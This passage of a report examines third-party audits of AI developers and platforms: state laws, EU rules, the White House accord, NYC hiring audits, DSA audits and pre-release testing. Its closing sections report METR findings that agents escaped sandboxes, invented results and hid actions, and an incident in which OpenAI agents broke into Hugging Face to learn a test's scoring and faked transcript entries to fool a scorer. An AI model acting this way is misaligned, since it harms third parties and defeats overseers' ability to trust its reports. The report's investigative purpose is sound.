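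Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its scope, exclusions and level, and the auditor to attest that any public summary is fair. This should help careful readers, but most people will see only the words "independently audited". It would therefore be sensible to put what the auditor took on trust in the first paragraph of the summary, where a journalist might quote it.

### When the company writes the criteria

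A developer audited against its own promises can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Some promises are already too weak to break. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework in which the company "may" ask outside experts for input before certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it asked anyone. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative". Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, have also defined acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so if one company lowers its standards, it could become acceptable for others to do the same.

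*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's frontier AI law, argues that checking compliance is therefore not enough. It calls for auditors to repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework could control the risks it addresses. In Cedar's case, a compliance reviewer would confirm that the filter had passed the framework's test. An auditor who also judged the framework might find that the test contained only 20 requests, all in English.

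Auditors need a standard for judging the framework. Brundage and colleagues concede that no detailed and widely accepted criteria exist for frontier AI, so for now the auditors would have to write some of them, as audit firms had to do under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Two firms using different criteria could easily reach different conclusions about the same company.

Compliance reviews are still worth doing in the meantime, because a company has little excuse for breaking its own written rules. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the promises that were too vague to test, which would put some pressure on the company to rewrite them. A reviewer with no knowledge of AI could also take about an afternoon to compare the framework with last year's version and list every promise the company has weakened or removed.

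## When must AI developers be audited?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the state's rules on safety frameworks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first American state law to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but Cooley (2026) notes that neither state's frontier law requires an independent audit. So as of December 2026, American developers that undergo outside safety audits do so by choice. European Union law already requires developers to test their most capable models, but the commitment to use outside testers comes from a voluntary code.

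### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than nine times that figure. A company that only uses a model, such as a furniture shop, is exempt. A start-up that trains a model with that much computing is exempt until its revenue passes $500 million, and then has 90 days to hire an auditor.

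Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Cooley, the framework must cover risk thresholds, safeguards, third-party evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and dangers from models the company uses internally, among other things. The auditor examines compliance with this part of the Act, and Wilson Sonsini reads the Act the same way. Separate duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours, therefore seem to fall outside the audit.

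The Act lists the topics but lets the developer set the thresholds. The auditor could fault Cedar for having no threshold for chemical weapons, or for ignoring the one it had, but perhaps not for setting it too high. The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the Act doesn't define, and recommend improvements. An auditor that returns the next year may have to judge changes it recommended.

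According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. Cooley adds that they must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards would cover how an auditor gathers evidence, but not how safe a model should be.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials also get the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see it. The Attorney General might be able to obtain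 it in an investigation. But no state official would routinely compare the two versions, so a developer that redacted too much would be unlikely to get caught.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million every 16 minutes. The maximum first penalty is no more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, and bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive.

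Complying with federal rules could also come to satisfy Illinois's audit rule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a provision that requires the state to list as qualifying any federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on audits.

### California: rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its author, Senator McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks.

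An applicant must show its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. It may accept a normal fee from the company it audits, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an organisation, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security.

The law gives developers only a modest reason to get audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against liability, and a later one would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final wording is much weaker, but it also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

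The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether Cedar follows the framework that California's frontier law requires would probably count, but METR's study of whether a model might escape human control probably would not, because it doesn't assess compliance with a statute.

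Auditors register without a test of competence. They submit their certifications, the standards they use and a description of up to 500 words, and the agency publishes these with a notice that it doesn't endorse them. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on reports and independence instead, and the agency sends findings against them to the state's accountancy board.

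The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access. This information would be very useful to outsiders, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company.

Lawmakers also weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also bars auditors from assigning someone to audit a company where that person had a major role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

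### Virginia: a study

Virginia's HB 797 places no duty on AI developers or auditors. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Act requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for AI auditors is feasible, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework, and its report was due on 1 November 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the Act by describing it as an instruction to recommend legislation on licensing AI auditors.

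### The European Union: outside evaluators, with exceptions

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer may use its own testers or outside ones.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further by committing signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate each such model as well. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience of testing models, and adequate security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

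A developer that has signed does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of dangerous abilities and have no known difference that would raise the risk. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5. This exception leaves scarce evaluators free for the models that need them most, but the developer itself makes the comparison.

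The second exception applies when the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launch dates in 2026. A developer that releases models this often would need standing contracts with evaluators.

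Signatories send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or explain why they used no evaluators. The public gets summaries at most. Even when outsiders do the work, the result is an evaluation rather than an audit, because no independent party has to conclude whether the developer kept its commitments.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. The fines apply to breaches of the Act and not of the Code, but a signatory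 that skipped outside evaluation without meeting either exception would find it harder to argue that its testing was adequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

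1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, for example in hacking and biological weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's design closely resembles that of a listed company, which has financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

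Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business. The criticism is still correct, because Cedar could hire the firm that designed its nerve-agent filter, have it test one chatbot for a week, publish nothing, and claim to have honoured the accord.

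### Access for the government before release

In June, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). AGORA's database entry for the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), dates it to 2 June and lists classified benchmarks for AI models among its contents.

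Government testers with early access may find serious faults, but outsiders can't rely on tests whose criteria and results are secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework that governs these tests. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

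The arrangement also may not be entirely voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it the functional equivalent of a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. Ten days after the order, export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those controls are a separate legal power, but a developer that has seen the government use them would think hard before refusing early access.

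### Bills in Congress

The federal proposal closest to financial audit is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would require large frontier developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees.

Three other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, rely more on the government's own examiners, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

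### How the measures compare with financial audit

The first row gives the rules for companies listed in the United States.

| Measure | Duty | Criteria | Auditor | What the public sees | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Every year | Accounting rules from an outside body | Licensed accountants; the PCAOB registers and inspects the firm | The full opinion, with the accounts | Investors can sue the company and the auditor; regulators can punish both |
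| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Topics from the Act, thresholds from the developer | Expert in frontier safety, no financial conflicts | A summary and a redacted report | State penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | None | The agency's criteria for auditors, due by 2028 | Can apply for state recognition | The criteria for auditors | None for ignoring the standards; an audit can be evidence in court |
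| California AB 1405 | None | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Must register from 2029 | The auditor's details | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Virginia HB 797 | None | None | None | Not applicable | None |
| EU AI Act and Code | Evaluation is compulsory; outside evaluators only under the Code | The Code's testing rules, with risk limits from the developer | Qualified and independent, no licence | Summaries at most | Fines of up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
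| White House accord | A promise | Whether controls work "as intended" | Not defined | Nothing required | No penalty in the accord |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Not published | The government | Nothing so far | No formal penalty for refusing |

Illinois comes closest to financial audit in requiring audits and publication, but its liability rules are much weaker. If an audited figure in Anthropic's prospectus were materially false, investors who bought the shares could sue both the company and its audit firm. To avoid liability, the audit firm would have to show that it had investigated with reasonable care. Someone harmed by a model after a clean Illinois audit couldn't sue the developer under the Act, because it rules out private lawsuits. A negligence claim might still succeed, but the victim would have to prove much more than the investors would.

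The state laws could strengthen each other. A developer that needs an Illinois audit in 2028 could choose an auditor that California has recognised, and under SB 813 the agency must accept work done for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois law could then require the audit and its publication, while California checks the auditor. But neither state has set the level of risk at which a developer should fail an audit.

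## What have audits of AI systems found and changed?

New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, but its law doesn't define a failing result. Auditors working under that law or the European Union's rules for large online platforms have published dozens of reports. Outside reviews of frontier developers are fewer and more recent, and most are evaluations or investigations rather than audits.

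### New York City's hiring tools

An employer must publish a summary of the yearly audit and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Usually neither the employer nor the auditor can examine the vendor's model or its training data.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched for these audits in autumn 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

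An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The missing reports therefore don't establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, it would be 9%.

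The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may have completed the audit and chosen not to publish it. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails sent for the study, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

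The published audits are poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are in general, because bad results may go unpublished. Of the 386 published impact ratios, which compare the selection rates of different groups, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Clients have a clear motive to do this, since a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and losing that case could cost far more than the city's fines. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

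New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

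The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking for a demonstration of the tool. These changes should help, but they came two and a half years after the law took effect, and they still let employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

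### Europe's audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. Large accounting firms do many of these audits. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must give a reasonable level of assurance, as in a financial audit.

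For each duty in the Act, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's audit rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, "positive with comments" means that the platform complied and the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements. A platform that broke a duty gets a negative conclusion, so "positive with comments" is not equivalent to a qualified opinion in a financial audit.

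*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Yet auditors reached negative conclusions on only 6% of the individual duties, down from 11% the year before. This can happen because one broken duty is normally enough for a negative overall opinion, so a platform that fails one duty out of dozens gets the same opinion as one that fails a quarter of them. Financial auditors avoid this by asking whether an error matters to the accounts as a whole.

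KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) describes the results as a steady improvement. KPMG sells these audits, so it has a reason to present them as working. Its own figures show that the results for some duties got much worse:

| Duty | Negative conclusions, 2024 reports | Negative conclusions, 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |
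| Give priority to reports from officially recognised experts | 0% | 23% |
| Process reports of illegal content promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
| Publish figures on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Avoid designs that manipulate users | About 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. KPMG's count may exaggerate this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article.

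### What the platform auditors wouldn't judge

Auditors often declined to reach a conclusion when the European Commission was already investigating the platform, so readers learned little about some of the regulator's main concerns. In the 2025 reports, auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of these investigations. Auditors reached no conclusion for 18% of services on the duty to assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

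Auditors could choose to assess matters that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* gives the example of FTI Consulting, which examined the risk assessments of X (formerly Twitter) in the first round despite the Commission's open case about them. FTI reported seeing no evidence that X had done them "in a robust and effective way". According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only provider to get a negative opinion on systemic risk in that round, while four services under investigation got disclaimers. X may have got the negative opinion only because its auditor was more willing to examine the issue, so the opinion does not necessarily show that X was worse than the other four.

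The next year, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The same circumstances had led the auditors of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for problems with advertising transparency and misleading users about verified accounts. That investigation began in 2023, so the auditor and the Commission may have been judging different periods.

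Researchers mainly criticize the auditors for checking mostly paperwork. On systemic risk, the auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round reports, found inconsistent methods and no advanced testing of the recommendation algorithms. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying the platforms' transparency practices.

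The criteria were also weak. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors judged eight platforms on the duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, but the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more carefully than others, so two "positive" conclusions may not be comparable.

The auditors gave most of the platforms a negative overall opinion, even though platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Many of the faults they found were procedural, however, such as sending notices late, and a platform can admit to those without much embarrassment.

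Some platforms also ignore the result. According to the European Commission, a platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations in a separate report, but the auditor can't make it comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people to less safe alternatives.

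### ChatGPT's turn

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT has 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

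OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so no DSA audit of ChatGPT exists yet. If its first audit follows the timetable of earlier DSA audits, the public will probably see the report in early 2028. The auditor will judge whether OpenAI met its duties under the Act, such as assessing systemic risks, which is different from measuring how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice.

Platforms now include generative AI in the risk assessments that auditors examine. Scott and Jahangir report that Google has added risks from people turning to AI when they think about suicide, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. An auditor can check that Google assessed these risks, but Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. As of 1 December, some of the 2026 reports had not appeared.

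### Tests before release

Frontier developers also let government institutes test some models, mostly under voluntary agreements. The main institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They usually report faults to the developer and don't give an overall opinion on whether a model is safe enough to release.

In September 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail what such testing had found. CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

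These results are useful, but OpenAI chose which of them to describe. CAISI also had early access to the product before it attacked the released version, so early access alone didn't keep the flaws from reaching customers.

Private evaluators often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1 states that an evaluator often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

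Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A disclosure like SecureBio's at least lets readers give less weight to a reassuring result.

### METR's look inside four developers

METR has focused on the agents that developers use for their own work. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found some of Anthropic's arguments unconvincing.

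METR then examined four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the joint report but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

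METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Some agents escaped their closed working environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without the company's permission, but that it wouldn't survive serious security measures (summarized in PulseAugur's *METR*).

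The 44 incidents don't show how often they occur, since the companies may have missed others. The conclusion about rogue deployments applies only to the models and security of early 2026, and all four companies have changed both since.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other during a hacking test. On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that an independent investigation of such an incident should answer. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day.

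METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. Six of these were close to questions on METR's list, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

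The investigation didn't cover three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The work therefore resembled the accountants' agreed-upon procedures more than an audit. Readers could learn from it what had happened, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

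The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. In total, they received about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days on site. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

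To check that the new set was reasonably complete, they took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the set covered a bit more than 90% of the relevant activity. An accountant uses the same logic when checking a list of departed employees against a separate source.

The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and had started looking for ways to cheat. Some had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those the investigators found were small experiments.

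The limits were serious:

- The investigators couldn't question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%.
- Those agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, without making clear that this was deceptive.
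- METR found no case of its AI agents lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

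*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was independent in some respects, because METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and told readers about the restrictions. One commenter on a forum copy of the report went too far in writing that "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense", but was right that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

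OpenAI published its own report on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The report drew partly on METR's findings, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for most of what it did in response.

### Did any of this make AI safer?

These AI cases don't show how much auditing improves safety, because nobody assigned the audits at random and there is rarely a separate measure of the harm they are meant to reduce. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers changed the audit rules for randomly chosen factories and then measured the pollution themselves.

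The fall in negative conclusions under the DSA is hard to interpret. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may also have become more lenient, and the second round included four services that hadn't been audited before. Even if platforms did improve, the audits may not be the reason. The Commission was investigating many of the same platforms, and it can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

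New York has the same problem, but worse, because nobody measured how biased the tools were before the law took effect. The company that stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city did so because of the law, but that doesn't mean applicants were treated more fairly. The people who now read their applications may be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

The effect of a particular finding is easier to trace. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent because CAISI found them, and customers were safer from those two attacks the next day. How much safer the product became overall depends on how many similar flaws CAISI missed.
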